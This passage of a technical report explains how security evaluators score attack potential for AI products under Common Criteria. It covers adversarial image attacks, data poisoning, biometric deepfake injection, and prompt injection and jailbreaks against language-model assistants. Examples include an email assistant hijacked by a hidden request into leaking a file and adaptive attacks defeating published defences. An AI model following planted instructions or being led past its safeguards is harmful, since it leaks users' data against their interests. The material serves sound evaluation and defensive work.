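#### Black-box and white-box knowledge

A white-box attacker can calculate how every pixel affects the model's answer. The simplest method, the fast gradient sign method, changes an image *x* with the correct label *y* as follows:

*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ *L*(*x*, *y*))

Here *L* measures the model's error, and its gradient ∇ₓ *L* shows which way to change each pixel to increase that error. The small number ε limits the change to any one pixel. ETSI lists this method among the tests that require full knowledge of the model, because the gradient depends on the parameters.

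A black-box attacker can estimate a gradient instead. The attacker adds random noise *u*ᵢ to the image many times, asks the model about each version, and gives more weight to the noise that raised the probability *F* of the wrong answer:

∇*F*(*x*) ≈ (1/σ*n*) Σᵢ *F*(*x* + σ*u*ᵢ) *u*ᵢ

Here σ is the strength of the noise, and *n* is the number of queries used for each estimate. An attacker who doesn't know the model's internals can rely on these estimates instead, but an attack needs many of them and therefore many queries.

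The term "white-box" describes what information an attack uses, and the knowledge factor scores how hard that information is to get. The same white-box attack therefore scores 0 for knowledge if the developer has published the model and 11 if only a few individuals can see it. ISO/IEC's description of full knowledge includes the training data, the architecture, the training settings and details of any defence, and a developer may guard each differently. An evaluator should find out which of them the attack needs before choosing a level.

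#### Queries

An attack that makes ten thousand queries at one per second takes just under three hours and scores 0 for elapsed time. If an evaluator counted each query as a sample of the product, the same attack would be rated "difficult" for window of opportunity and score 10 on that factor.

Time is usually a better measure than window of opportunity, because someone who owns the product can query it all night without risk and without using anything up. Evaluators should give points for window of opportunity only if the operator limits queries or watches for suspicious ones. They can then count accounts, as for the gateway.

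#### GPU time

When an attacker computes on many GPUs at once, the evaluator can score the calendar time and count the GPUs as equipment, as with a thousand agents running in parallel. A table that gave points directly for GPU hours would need a rule for which of these two factors the points replace, or evaluators would count the same computation twice. It would also need frequent updating, because GPUs keep getting faster.

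#### Imperceptibility

The requirement that changes to an image be imperceptible fits the five factors least well, because it is a restriction on the attacker and not a resource. *Evaluation Metrics*, documentation for the open testing library HEART, treats both the size of the change to an image and the number of queries as measures of attack effort. It recommends measuring a model's performance as a function of effort. The resulting curve is more informative than one score, but the evaluator still has to choose a point on it.

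How to treat the visibility of a change depends on who can see the image. A bright patch on a shopping item may alarm a cashier, and that risk belongs under window of opportunity. If no person looks at the image, as with the files uploaded to the gateway, the evaluator shouldn't require a subtle change. It seems simplest to state the visibility limit in the definition of a successful attack and not score it separately.

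#### Digital and physical attacks

A digital attack changes the image file after the camera has taken the picture. A physical attack changes the scene, for example with a sticker, and has to keep working as the distance, angle and light vary. The physical attack usually takes more development, but the digital one requires access to the images before the model processes them. On a photo-tagging website the attacker can upload an altered image, but in a car they first have to break into the computer, and the rating should include that break-in.

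### The three assurance levels

ISO/IEC sketch how a laboratory would select attacks at three levels of risk to the product's users.

| Risk to users | Example | Attacks to concentrate on | Attacks to leave out or limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | personal use with no security role | black-box attacks with little or no knowledge of the product | attacks that train a model to generate adversarial examples or patches |
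| Significant | an automated checkout that recognises items such as drinks | physical attacks that researchers have demonstrated in the real world | subtle digital changes to images |
| High | object detection for autonomous driving | white-box attacks, especially ones that have broken the same or a similar defence | none named |

A shopper at the checkout might stick a patch on a bottle so that the system misses it or identifies it as something cheaper. For autonomous driving, the laboratory also has to make promising digital attacks work physically, allowing for camera position, lighting and where the altered patch appears. This work is as much research as testing, and it could easily take longer than reading the papers.

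The examples are sensible starting points, but they select attacks by type, while attack potential depends on the total score across the five factors. Low points for one factor can offset high points for another, so an attack that sounds difficult may still have a very low total. For example, a white-box attack may take a student only a few days if the developer has published the model and somebody else has published the code. The scheme names white-box attacks only at the highest level, so a laboratory that followed the examples literally might not try one on the checkout.

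### Rating attacks on vehicle cameras without elapsed time

In *Security of the Image Processing Pipeline in Autonomous Vehicles*, Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024) similarly used the car industry's table to rate 38 published attacks. The attacks occur at four points along the path from the scene to the software: the physical world, the image sensor, the processing that prepares the image, and the application that interprets it.

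They kept the usual points for expertise and equipment but redefined two other factors.

| Factor | Level | Points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge | black-box | 0 |
| | grey-box (partial knowledge) | 5 |
| | white-box | 11 |
| Window of opportunity | works from up to 100 m | 0 |
| | up to 10 m | 1 |
| | up to 1 m | 4 |
| | up to 10 cm, or remote | 10 |

Distance is easy to find in a paper, so two people should usually choose the same level for window of opportunity. This helps because analysts disagree about this factor in particular. Breier and Hou cite Greiner and colleagues, who found that attack-potential ratings in the car industry were inconsistent and that analysts understood window of opportunity very differently. Breier and Hou also cite Kamtam and colleagues, who found that the factor doesn't distinguish remote attacks from physical ones.

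Distance doesn't measure how long the attacker is exposed. Someone can put up a sticker at night and leave, while someone with a laser has to stay and aim it. The 10 points for "remote" make sense for this target because the attacker has to alter images inside the car's software, which often means compromising another component first. On a public image-recognition service, remote access would be the easiest kind, so the scale shouldn't be copied to other products.

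Kühr and colleagues say they left out elapsed time because most of the attacks exploit hardware characteristics, which they think distorts the factor's meaning. They also define it partly as the time needed to develop and apply a mitigation, although in the generic table it covers the attacker's work. A better reason for omitting it might be that few of the papers would have included the elapsed time.

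Leaving out time affects the results because Kühr and colleagues kept the standard's thresholds. Time can contribute up to 19 points, so some attacks look easier than they would under the full table. For example, Kühr and colleagues rate the sticker attack on object detectors by Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2019) as white-box (11 points), with specialised equipment (4) and a range of up to 100 m (0). If the attack takes one expert (6), the total is 21, which means low feasibility. A month of work would add 4 points, and the resulting 25 would mean very low feasibility.

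Thirteen of the 38 attacks were high risk, a rating that combines feasibility with the harm to the vehicle and its passengers. None of the five high-risk physical attacks required knowledge of the system. Two of these used light from standard equipment and took little skill, so they scored no more than about 4 points. The sticker attack had a risk of only 2 on a scale of 1 to 5, mostly because white-box knowledge added 11 points. If the carmaker used a detector that anyone can download, the attack would score 10, which would make its feasibility high and raise its risk to 4.

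One of the researchers behind the hardware ratings described earlier had already questioned whether one total is enough. In *RMF*, Schröder and Breier (2024) built and tested a framework for measuring the security of machine learning in autonomous vehicles. They concluded that no single value could represent the attacker's effort, and used four values that the reader has to interpret individually. This avoids treating a month of computing as equal to a piece of inside information. A certification body still has to say yes or no, so somebody would need a rule for combining the four. Publishing the factor values next to the total would keep most of the information.

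### Three published attacks with illustrative scores

The ratings in this part are illustrative and use the points from the generic table. They come neither from ISO/IEC nor from the researchers who developed the attacks.

#### A query-based attack

In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) used the noise method described above to make a standard image classifier give a wrong label of their choice. The number of queries they needed depended heavily on how much information the model returned in each answer.

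| What the model returns | Success rate | Median queries | Time at one query a second | Points for that time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| probabilities for all labels | 99.2% | 11,550 | 3.2 hours | 0 |
| probabilities for the top labels only | 93.6% | 49,624 | 13.8 hours | 0 |
| the label alone | 90% | 2.7 million | 31 days | 7 |

Hiding the probabilities can therefore add as many as 7 points, but only at this query rate. At ten queries a second, the longest attack takes about three days and scores 1 point. Later label-only attacks also need far fewer queries, so a developer shouldn't rely on those points for the life of a certificate.

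The rating below assumes that the model returns all the probabilities and that the attacker has free access to a copy. The first attacker is an expert who takes up to a month to develop the method. A later attacker is proficient and gets the published code to work within a week.

#### A physical patch

The patch rating uses a sticker attack like the one by Zhao and colleagues, with the same assumptions about time and skill. The first attacker needs parameters that the developer restricts to particular teams, which adds 7 points. The later attacker faces a product built on a published model. Putting up the sticker takes less than a day, so the window of opportunity is "easy". A printer and a graphics card count as standard equipment here, although Kühr and colleagues rated the equipment specialised.

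#### Poisoned training data

Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, attacked models that learn partly from unlabelled images. Adding crafted images equal to 0.1% of the dataset was enough to make the trained model misclassify an image he had chosen. For an automated checkout trained on 500,000 unlabelled photos from shops, 0.1% would be 500 photos.

*Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* (2026), a catalogue from Japan's AI Safety Institute, lists the ability to inject training data as the attacker's basic requirement for such attacks. The rating assumes that the attacker uploads the photos over several days, which makes the window of opportunity "moderate". It also assumes that the attacker must know how the maker collects photos, and that shops get this information under a non-disclosure agreement.

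| Factor | Queries: first attacker | Queries: later attacker | Patch: first attacker | Patch: later attacker, published model | Poisoning: first attacker | Poisoning: later attacker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elapsed time | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Expertise | 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the TOE | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
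| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 4 | 18 | 5 | 17 | 11 |
| Highest AVA_VAN level | 2 | none | 3 | none | 3 | 2 |

The patch loses the most points, 13 of 18, and more than half of the loss comes from the published model. The other two attacks lose 6 points each. Poisoning still scores 11 for the later attacker, 7 of them for knowledge and window of opportunity, because published code doesn't give anyone access to the training data. A maker can keep the poisoning score high by controlling where its images come from, even if every technique is public.

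The poisoning score also depends on how the evaluator treats waiting. Suppose the maker retrains the model only once every few months, and the later attacker works for a week and then waits 12 weeks. The attack then takes three months and scores 10 for time, which raises the total from 11 to 20 and the highest level from AVA_VAN.2 to AVA_VAN.4. ENISA's rule for larger hardware devices divides unattended time by three, which would reduce the 13 weeks to five. Time would then score 7 and the total would be 17, enough for AVA_VAN.3. The new standard should settle how to count waiting, since otherwise a maker could gain two levels by retraining less often. Waiting should add points only to the extent that it gives the maker a chance to find and remove the images.

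The table also leaves out how easily someone can repeat each attack. The query attack produces one altered image, and each further image needs a new search. A finished patch can be reused, so a layman who downloads the file, prints it and puts it up scores only 1 point. Separate columns for identification and exploitation, as in the smartcard table, would show this difference. ISO/IEC cite the smartcard table as their precedent, but they don't say whether the new table will have both columns.

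An attack that succeeds against one model in published research may fail on a product. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested existing physical attacks on commercial traffic-sign recognition systems. Some attacks worked every time against certain functions of certain systems, but overall success was much lower than earlier research had suggested. One likely reason is that commercial systems keep a sign in memory after detecting it, so an attacker trying to hide the sign has to prevent even a brief detection. The ratings of 18 and 5 for the patch therefore count only if the laboratory gets a patch to work on the TOE itself.

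### Published code and expertise

ISO/IEC assume that the weakest attacker knows little about deep learning, so they would leave out attacks that train a model to generate adversarial examples. Inventing such an attack requires knowledge of deep learning, but running the inventor's code may not. Open testing libraries include many attacks so that developers can check their own models, and attackers can use the same libraries.

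An attacker with public code still needs some skill. In the 2025 experiments in *Testing the limits*, the best attack and its best settings depended on the model's architecture, so a user who runs every method with its default settings may miss a weakness that a better-informed attacker would find. "Proficient" therefore seems a reasonable default for an attack with public code, and "layman" for a finished patch or a tool that needs no adjustment. "Expert" would still suit a product whose defence requires a new attack.

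In the illustrations above, the change from expert to proficient removes only 3 points and the time saved removes another 3, but together they take the query attack from AVA_VAN.2 to no level. A laboratory that used the score in the original paper to exclude this attack would have to reassess it after the code was released. A coding agent may also be able to rebuild an attack from a paper that has no code, so treating the absence of code as lasting protection would be risky.

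### Attacks developed on a substitute model

An attacker without the target model's parameters can often develop the attack on a substitute model, as in the gateway example. The attacker collects images like those the target handles, and may use the target to label them. The attacker then trains the substitute on the labeled images, uses its gradients to make adversarial examples, and tries them on the target. This can work because models trained for the same task often make similar mistakes.

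In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2017), Papernot and colleagues had an online service label 6,400 images of handwritten digits, trained a substitute model on the labels, and made altered images that fooled the substitute. The service misread 84.24% of these altered images. At one query a second, the labelling would take less than two hours.

Attacks that use a substitute model have both white-box and black-box features. The calculation is white-box, but the attacker has full knowledge only of the substitute, which they trained themselves. The knowledge factor covers only knowledge of the target of evaluation (TOE), so the attack scores 0 on that factor, and the work of building the substitute counts towards time and expertise. An evaluator who gave the attack 11 points for knowledge because the paper used gradients could raise its total by two bands.

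Digits are an easy case, and the 2025 results on traffic signs give reason not to assume that attacks carry over to commercial products. Transfer is also less reliable when the attacker wants a specific wrong answer, such as a stop sign read as a speed limit, than when any mistake will do. The laboratory could measure transfer directly by developing attacks on several public models of the same type, trying them on the TOE, and rating whichever successful attack needs the least effort. If none works, the knowledge points for a white-box attack are much better justified.

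### When the model is public or leaks

Selecting attacks by score would work poorly if a laboratory excluded white-box attacks before checking whether an attacker can get the model. In the simplest case, the product is built on a model that anyone can download. The maker may keep its own adjustments secret, but the attacker can still use the public model as an excellent substitute for the product's model.

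Attackers can also obtain a secret model. AISI Japan's catalogue lists published attacks that extract an image model by sending it many queries, and others that recover a model through physical access to the device or its memory. These attacks don't apply to every product. An automated checkout that runs the model inside the shop is more exposed than a service on the developer's own computers, since an attacker can buy the same machine and take it apart.

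In the patch example, the first attacker had inside information and the patch scored 18. Suppose the attacker instead extracts the model from a purchased machine, and the whole attack takes two months. Time scores 7, expertise 6, knowledge 0 and the window 1, for a total of 14, so the product can still meet AVA_VAN.3. If the model is public from the start and the attack takes a month, the score is 11 and the product can meet only AVA_VAN.2. With public code as well, the score is 5 and the product fails at every level.

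All four are white-box attacks with the same effect on the model, so sorting papers by the white-box label can't separate them. Before discarding any white-box paper, the laboratory would need to establish which parts of the model are public, whether someone with the product can extract the rest, and how well attacks developed on similar models work against it. It would have to repeat the check if the developer later released the model. The search might then take longer than ISO/IEC hope, but the laboratory would discard only papers whose attacks the assumed attacker couldn't carry out.

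## Rating attacks on biometric systems, including deepfakes

The points table for image recognition is still a draft, but evaluators have rated attacks on biometric systems for years. These systems recognise people by a physical or behavioural characteristic, such as a face, fingerprint or voice, and many now do so with a trained model. A supporting document from Common Criteria (2010) gives examples of rating attacks on fingerprint verification. Later documents extend the ratings to faces, eyes, veins and deepfakes.

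### Presentation attacks and injection attacks

In a presentation attack, the attacker shows something false to the sensor, such as a mask, a printed photo or a fake finger. In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the sensor and feeds a false image, video or recording into the system behind it.

Remote identity checks are especially exposed to injection because the camera belongs to the applicant. When somebody opens a bank account online, the bank's software compares a selfie or video with the photo on an identity document, but the bank can't be sure the video came from a camera. ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), the first working draft of ISO/IEC 25456, lists several methods of injection. On a computer, the attacker can install a virtual camera, a program that a web page detects as a webcam. Phones give priority to the built-in camera, so the attacker may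 instead run the app on an emulated phone or intercept the app's calls to the camera.

The injected material can be as simple as a stolen photo. If the check asks the applicant to smile or turn their head, the attacker can use a live face swap, which puts the victim's face on the attacker's moving head. A product therefore needs to detect both the virtual camera and the false face. If it detects only the virtual camera, an attacker who finds another way to inject the video can use the same deepfake.

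### ISO/IEC 19989 and the points for presentation attacks

*Information security — Criteria and methodology for security evaluation of biometric systems* (ISO/IEC, 2020), the ISO/IEC 19989 series, covers recognising the right person and detecting presentation attacks, which the general Common Criteria standards don't address. It supplies security requirements that a developer can put in a Security Target, for example that the product must not accept a fake finger. It also adds steps for evaluators at AVA_VAN.2 to AVA_VAN.4, and one of its mandatory annexes covers attack potential. The third part covers presentation attacks and includes example ratings and a clause on minimum test sizes and maximum error rates. According to ISO/IEC, a committee draft is due to replace the first part.

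BIO-iTC, a technical community that writes Common Criteria requirements for unlocking phones and computers with biometrics, has its own table. The points below come from its *SD BIO v1.1*, which draws on the ISO work and on BEAT, a research project on biometric testing.

| Factor | Levels | Identification | Exploitation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elapsed time | one day; one week; two weeks; one month; longer | 0; 1; 2; 4; 8 | 0; 2; 4; 8; 16 |
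| Expertise | layman; proficient; expert; multiple experts | 0; 2; 4; 8 | 0; 4; 8; – |
| Knowledge of the TOE | public; restricted; sensitive; critical | 0; 2; 4; 8 | – |
| Access to the TOE | easy; moderate; difficult | 0; 2; 4 | 0; 4; 8 |
| Access to the victim's characteristic | without notice; non-cooperative; cooperative | – | 0; 2; 4 |
| Equipment | standard; specialised; bespoke | 0; 2; 4 | 0; 4; 8 |

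The product fails at every AVA_VAN level if the total is below 10 points. It can meet AVA_VAN.2 with 10–19 points, AVA_VAN.3 with 20–29, AVA_VAN.4 with 30–39 and AVA_VAN.5 with 40 or more.

The biometric table differs from the generic one mainly by splitting window of opportunity into two factors, access to the product and access to the victim's biometric traits. An attacker can lift a fingerprint from a glass without the victim noticing, which scores 0, but a detailed 3D face scan needs the victim's cooperation and scores 4. Exploitation scores twice as many points as identification for time, expertise, equipment and access to the product, so an easily repeated attack scores low even if it was hard to invent.

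Suppose an expert spends a week inventing a material for fake fingers that unlock a phone, and a proficient person can then make such a finger in a day. Identification scores 5 (1 for time and 4 for expertise). Exploitation scores 8 (4 for expertise and 4 for access), because BIO-iTC tells evaluators to rate access as "moderate" for a phone that limits failed attempts. The total is 13, so the phone can still meet AVA_VAN.2. If the expert publishes the recipe and a layman can follow it, the total falls to 5 and the phone fails.

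BIO-iTC also mentions hill climbing, in which the attacker repeatedly changes a fake sample and keeps the changes that raise the system's matching score. This resembles the query-based attack on image classifiers. An attacker who must first break into the device's electronics to read the scores needs a second kind of expertise, so the rating becomes "multiple experts".

### Combining a success rate with an effort level

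A fake finger may work only one time in ten, so the evaluator needs a rule for when the attack counts as a success. Under BIO-iTC's instructions for testing with a standard set of fakes, the evaluator makes three copies of each type of fake for each of three test subjects and presents each copy ten times. A fake that matches once or never counts as harmless. If it matches twice, the evaluator tries it ten more times. The product fails if a fake matches a third time at any point.

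The table below shows how often this rule catches a fake. It assumes that all nine copies are equally good and that tries are independent. The last column is for a phone that allows five tries.

| Success rate per try | One copy fails the phone | At least one of nine does | Attacker unlocks the phone in five tries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 4% | 32% | 23% |
| 10% | 20% | 86% | 41% |
| 20% | 59% | over 99.9% | 67% |

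The rule reliably catches a fake that works one time in five but usually misses one that works one time in twenty, even though that fake would unlock nearly a quarter of stolen phones. If the phone passes this first round, the evaluator improves the most promising fakes and tries them as often as time allows. Both rounds have to fit into one week, so the evaluation can miss fakes that take longer to develop.

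The test of how often a system mistakes one person for another is far stricter. In BIO-iTC's example, a developer claims that a stranger can unlock the phone no more than 0.01% of the time. Supporting that claim with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 comparisons between different people without a single false match, which the developer can get by comparing each of 174 people with the other 173. A fake that works one time in ten gives an attacker about a 40% chance of getting in over five tries, which is about 4,000 times the 0.01% claimed for a stranger. A low error rate for strangers is therefore little evidence that the phone resists attack.

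ISO/IEC 30107-3, the standard for testing presentation attack detection, links the two measures in its list of terms, which includes an error rate "at the given attack potential". This is the share of attacks at that level that the product wrongly classifies as genuine use. Averaging this rate over all types of fake would be misleading. If nine types never work and a tenth works half the time, the average is 5%, but an attacker will choose the tenth type and succeed half the time.

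In its biometric certification, the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that promotes signing in without passwords, also sorts fakes into levels by the time, skill and equipment needed to make them. It tests how often each type succeeds.

### CEN/TS 18099 and its ISO successor

CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), also known as CEN/TS 18099, is the European specification for injection attacks. ISO/IEC 25456 builds on it. The headings in CEN's final draft name the same seven factors as the ISO working draft, which has these points:

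| Factor | Levels | Identification | Exploitation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time, in working days | under an hour; 1 day; 3 days; 7 days; 25 days; longer | 0; 1; 2; 3; 6; 10 | 0; 3; 4; 6; 8; 10 |
| Expertise | layperson; proficient; expert; multiple experts | 0; 2; 5; 7 | 0; 2; 4; 6 |
| Knowledge of the TOE | public; restricted; sensitive; critical | 0; 2; 4; 6 | 0; 2; 3; 5 |
| Equipment | standard; specialised; bespoke; multiple bespoke | 0; 2; 4; 6 | 0; 4; 6; 10 |
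| Access to the TOE | easy; moderate; difficult | 0; 2; 4 | 0; 2; 4 |
| Access to the victim's characteristic | easy or not needed; moderate; difficult | 0; 4; 8 | 0; 4; 8 |
| Scrutiny | none; overseen | 0; 2 | 0; 3 |

The draft calls the identification of an attack "discovery", because in biometrics "identification" already means searching a database for a person. Four of the seven factors match generic ones, and the other three split up the generic factor "window of opportunity". The bands have the same limits as BIO-iTC's, but a total of 10–19 corresponds to AVA_VAN.1, 20–29 to AVA_VAN.2 and 30–39 to AVA_VAN.3. The same total can therefore correspond to one level lower than it would for a fake finger.

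ISO/IEC's *Ballot text for NP 25456 Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024) gave voice-changing software as an example of specialised equipment. The 2025 draft replaces it with a 3D camera. ISO/IEC don't explain the change, but voice-changing software is now so easy to get that "standard" would be the natural rating. That rating would take 6 points off the score of an attack that needs the software in both phases.

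The draft has three levels of evaluation, each with its own rule for passing.

| Level | What the laboratory tries | Working time | A successful attack fails the product if it scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | no attacks, only a statement of conformity | self-assessment, or 2–3 person-days | 19 or less |
| Substantial | at least 10 types of false sample and 2 injection methods | 25 person-days | 39 or less |
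| High | at least 15 types and 3 methods | at least 30 person-days | any total, unless a factor is "not practical" |

This is stricter than the bands imply. If an attack scoring 35 breaks a product, the product fails the "substantial" evaluation, even though it still reaches AVA_VAN.3 under the bands. The EUCC requires no more than AVA_VAN.2 for "substantial".

The draft does not set a success rate below which attacks are tolerated. Succeeding once counts as discovery and repeating the success once counts as exploitation, however many tries each takes. So, as with the file-checking gateway, a low success rate adds few points to an attack's score unless the service limits tries.

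A detector could stop every deepfake by rejecting everyone, so the laboratory also makes at least 300 attempts as legitimate users. The product's rejection rate for these attempts must be about as low as the rate stated in the Security Target, and ISO/IEC recommend a maximum of 15%, or 45 out of 300.

One provision could leave a deepfake detector untested. If the laboratory can't inject anything in the time available, it doesn't have to make any false samples. The product then passes because of its camera checks, and the evaluation doesn't show how well the detector would work if an attacker later got around them.

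Laboratories have begun to offer these tests. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) reports that the American laboratory iBeta tests products up to Level 3 of the European specification, and that ISO/IEC 25456 should come out in 2027. ISO/IEC list that standard as a working draft. A separate proposal, ISO/IEC's *Biometric deepfake attack detection*, would set rules for testing and reporting how well products detect deepfakes.

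The scale of the threat is harder to establish. Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* mentions a forecast of more than 4 billion injection attacks by 2028. Like the forecasts discussed earlier, this one doesn't give an evaluator a value to enter in a points table.

### A deepfake scored for a specialist and for a novice

Suppose a bank checks new customers' identities on a web page. The page asks applicants to turn their head, smile and blink, and software compares the video with the photo on an identity document. No employee watches, and applicants can try as often as they like. An attacker injects a live face swap into the video feed to pass as somebody else. This attack uses AI to generate the face and also targets AI, because the bank's models have to accept the face as genuine and as the victim's.

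In the first rating, a specialist team spends 20 working days building the face-swap tool and a camera driver that the page can't distinguish from a real one. ISO/IEC's example of "multiple experts" combines motion design with penetration testing, which fits this work well. The team's instructions let a proficient person repeat the attack in an afternoon. In the second rating, a finished tool is already public, and a novice needs one afternoon to get it working and another to use it on a victim.

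| Factor | Specialists: identification | Specialists: exploitation | Novice: identification | Novice: exploitation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time | 6 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Expertise | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Knowledge of the TOE | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Access to the TOE | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Access to the victim's face | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scrutiny | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 13 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

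The specialists' attack scores 18 and the novice's scores 4. The AI adds no points to either score, in line with the convention suggested for other AI-assisted attacks. Identification accounts for 12 of the 14 points of difference, because the public tool replaces the development work. Once the tool is public, evaluators should use the lower score.

The other tables give similar verdicts, although they disagree about the specialists by one level.

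| Table | Specialists | Highest AVA_VAN level | Novice | Highest AVA_VAN level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISO/IEC 25456 draft | 18 | 1 | 4 | none |
| BIO-iTC | 16 | 2 | 0 | none |
| Generic | 12 | 2 | 0 | none |

Under the draft's rule for passing, both attacks defeat the product at every evaluation level. A victim's face is so easy to find online that a face-swap attack can hardly reach the 40 points the product needs to pass at "substantial". If the tool were available only to selected buyers and counted as specialised equipment, the novice's score would rise from 4 to 10.

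Having a bank employee watch remotely adds 5 points, which brings the totals to 23 and 9. But the draft is inconsistent about how well an employee can detect an attack. It rates scrutiny as "not practical" when a guard is physically close and the check is thorough, and that rating rules the attack out. Its example of a thorough check is an operator in a remote identity check who asks the applicant to move a hand in front of their face. Elsewhere, the draft describes an attacker using a high-quality face swap to fool an operator who makes the same request. An evaluator should therefore test the hand movement before giving credit for it, since this entry can turn a failure into a pass at "high".

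These ratings cover only the face. An impostor also needs the victim's identity document or a convincing forgery, and none of the seven factors clearly covers the effort of getting one. If the TOE is the whole identity check, the evaluator has to count that effort as part of the attack.

### What other models can borrow

ISO/IEC 19989 shows that Common Criteria can handle a function that sometimes makes mistakes, if the standard provides suitable requirements and test sizes. ISO/IEC 26160 could provide these for other kinds of AI. The test with legitimate users is also worth copying. For example, the gateway's evaluator should measure how many harmless files get through.

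BIO-iTC's collection of test attacks may be the most useful example of how to keep evaluations up to date. For each fake, it gives the materials, instructions, variations and a suggested rating, and evaluators must use the latest version when testing starts. Adding a new attack to such a collection should be much quicker than revising a points table. BIO-iTC also counts any biometric database the attacker needs as equipment, and evaluators could score training data for attacks on other models the same way.

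Some of the method works only because biometrics has unusually clear right answers. The laboratory knows whose face it enrolled, so it can tell at once whether the system accepted an impostor. Access to the victim's characteristic is also an unusual factor, because it depends on the body part and not on the quality of the product. An iris image that requires special equipment and the victim's full cooperation adds 8 points in each phase that needs it, while a face image from social media adds none. If a deepfake tool works on someone's face, that person also can't replace the face as they would a stolen password.

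## Rating attacks on language models and agents

An attack on a language model may take only a few sentences, whereas an attack on a face-recognition check takes at least a false face. Many attacks on language models therefore require very little effort, and the easiest ones score zero.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

In a *jailbreak*, the user tries to get around a model's restrictions, for example by presenting a forbidden request as part of a story. In a *prompt injection*, someone other than the user plants instructions in content that the model will read. According to Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) in *The Attacker Moves Second*, jailbreaks usually produce material that could harm the public, while prompt injections harm particular users, for example by leaking their data or deleting their files. Salbego (2026), in *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*, lists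 documents, tool results, support tickets and web pages as places where attackers can hide the instructions.

Prompt injection works because a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data. *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) describes the input as a single sequence of tokens in which nothing marks off the developer's instructions. Developers can add labels and train the model to respect them, but training only makes the model less likely to follow the wrong text.

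### An email assistant with a score of zero

Suppose a company sells an assistant that reads an employee's email, searches the employer's files and sends replies. The Security Target states that outsiders can't use the assistant to obtain internal documents, and the product relies on the model alone to prevent this. An attacker sends an email with a hidden request for a file. When the employee asks for a summary of the inbox, the assistant reads the request and sends the attacker the file.

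| Factor | What the attack takes | Points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elapsed time | minutes | 0 |
| Expertise | layman | 0 |
| Knowledge of the TOE | public | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited, since anyone can send an email | 0 |
| Equipment | a browser | 0 |
| Total | | 0 |

The assistant fails at every AVA_VAN level, which seems right, because a certificate would mislead customers if a stranger could break the product with one email. Such products seem to be common. Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) covers a review of 100 agents in commercial use, of which only 11% withstood a single hostile document. If the document took little skill to write, the rest would also fail at every level.

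A more resistant model doesn't necessarily raise an attack's score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for 1,810 prompt injections from a collection by the testing company Gray Swan. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But any attack in the collection that works still scores 0, because it is already written and anyone who has it can send it in minutes. The improvement therefore matters only if the Security Target sets a tolerated success rate.

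### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

The Gray Swan attacks also weren't written specifically for GPT-6 Astra. Nasr and colleagues showed how much that can matter by attacking 12 published defences, most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. In one of their methods, a language model suggests variations of an attack, a program tries them on the defended system, and the next round starts from the best ones. They also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants.

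| Type of defence | How it works | Success rate of adapted attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Added instructions | mark the trusted text or repeat the user's request | over 95%, compared with as little as 1% for a fixed set of attacks |
| Training | train the model on known attacks | 96% for one defence, compared with 2% for a fixed set |
| Detectors | a second model flags suspicious text | over 90% for three detectors, 71% for a fourth |
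| Hidden checks | run a test the attacker doesn't know about | 76% for one defence, 95% if the attacker knew how it worked |

The human competitors beat every defence they faced. As a group, they succeeded in every case in a selected subset, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of them. This doesn't show that any one competitor could have succeeded in every case.

These results show that the defences fail, but they don't provide a score. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and deliberately did not study how hard each defence was to break. They argue that a defence offers no real computational security if a cluster of graphics cards can break it in 24 hours. The generic table is nearly as strict. A day on a cluster scores 0 for time and perhaps 4 for specialised equipment. A proficient operator adds 3, which brings the total to 7, and the product fails.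 The total reaches 10, enough for AVA_VAN.2, only if the attack needs an expert.

The hidden check also shows that keeping a defence secret may add little protection. The attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how the check worked, and 95% of the time when the attacker did. An evaluator who gave points for knowledge of the defence would score the attack too high.

Training on more attacks may not help either. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) reports that such training left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may repeat the same attack many times. But OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra's improvement partly to training against an automated attacker. Perhaps the variety of the attacks explains the difference. In any case, a laboratory should report how many different kinds of attack it tried, since resisting ten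 thousand versions of one attack is weak evidence of resistance to others.

### How long experts take to break current safeguards

The best measurements of effort concern jailbreaks. The UK's AI Security Institute measures how long its experts take to find a *universal jailbreak*, a method that works across many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart. The experts broke the first in 10 minutes with a publicly known method, but the second took them more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. The Decoder reports that the institute took six hours to find a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including tasks for agents.

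The ratings below assume public knowledge, unlimited access and standard equipment. They also assume that a proficient person could have used the publicly known method.

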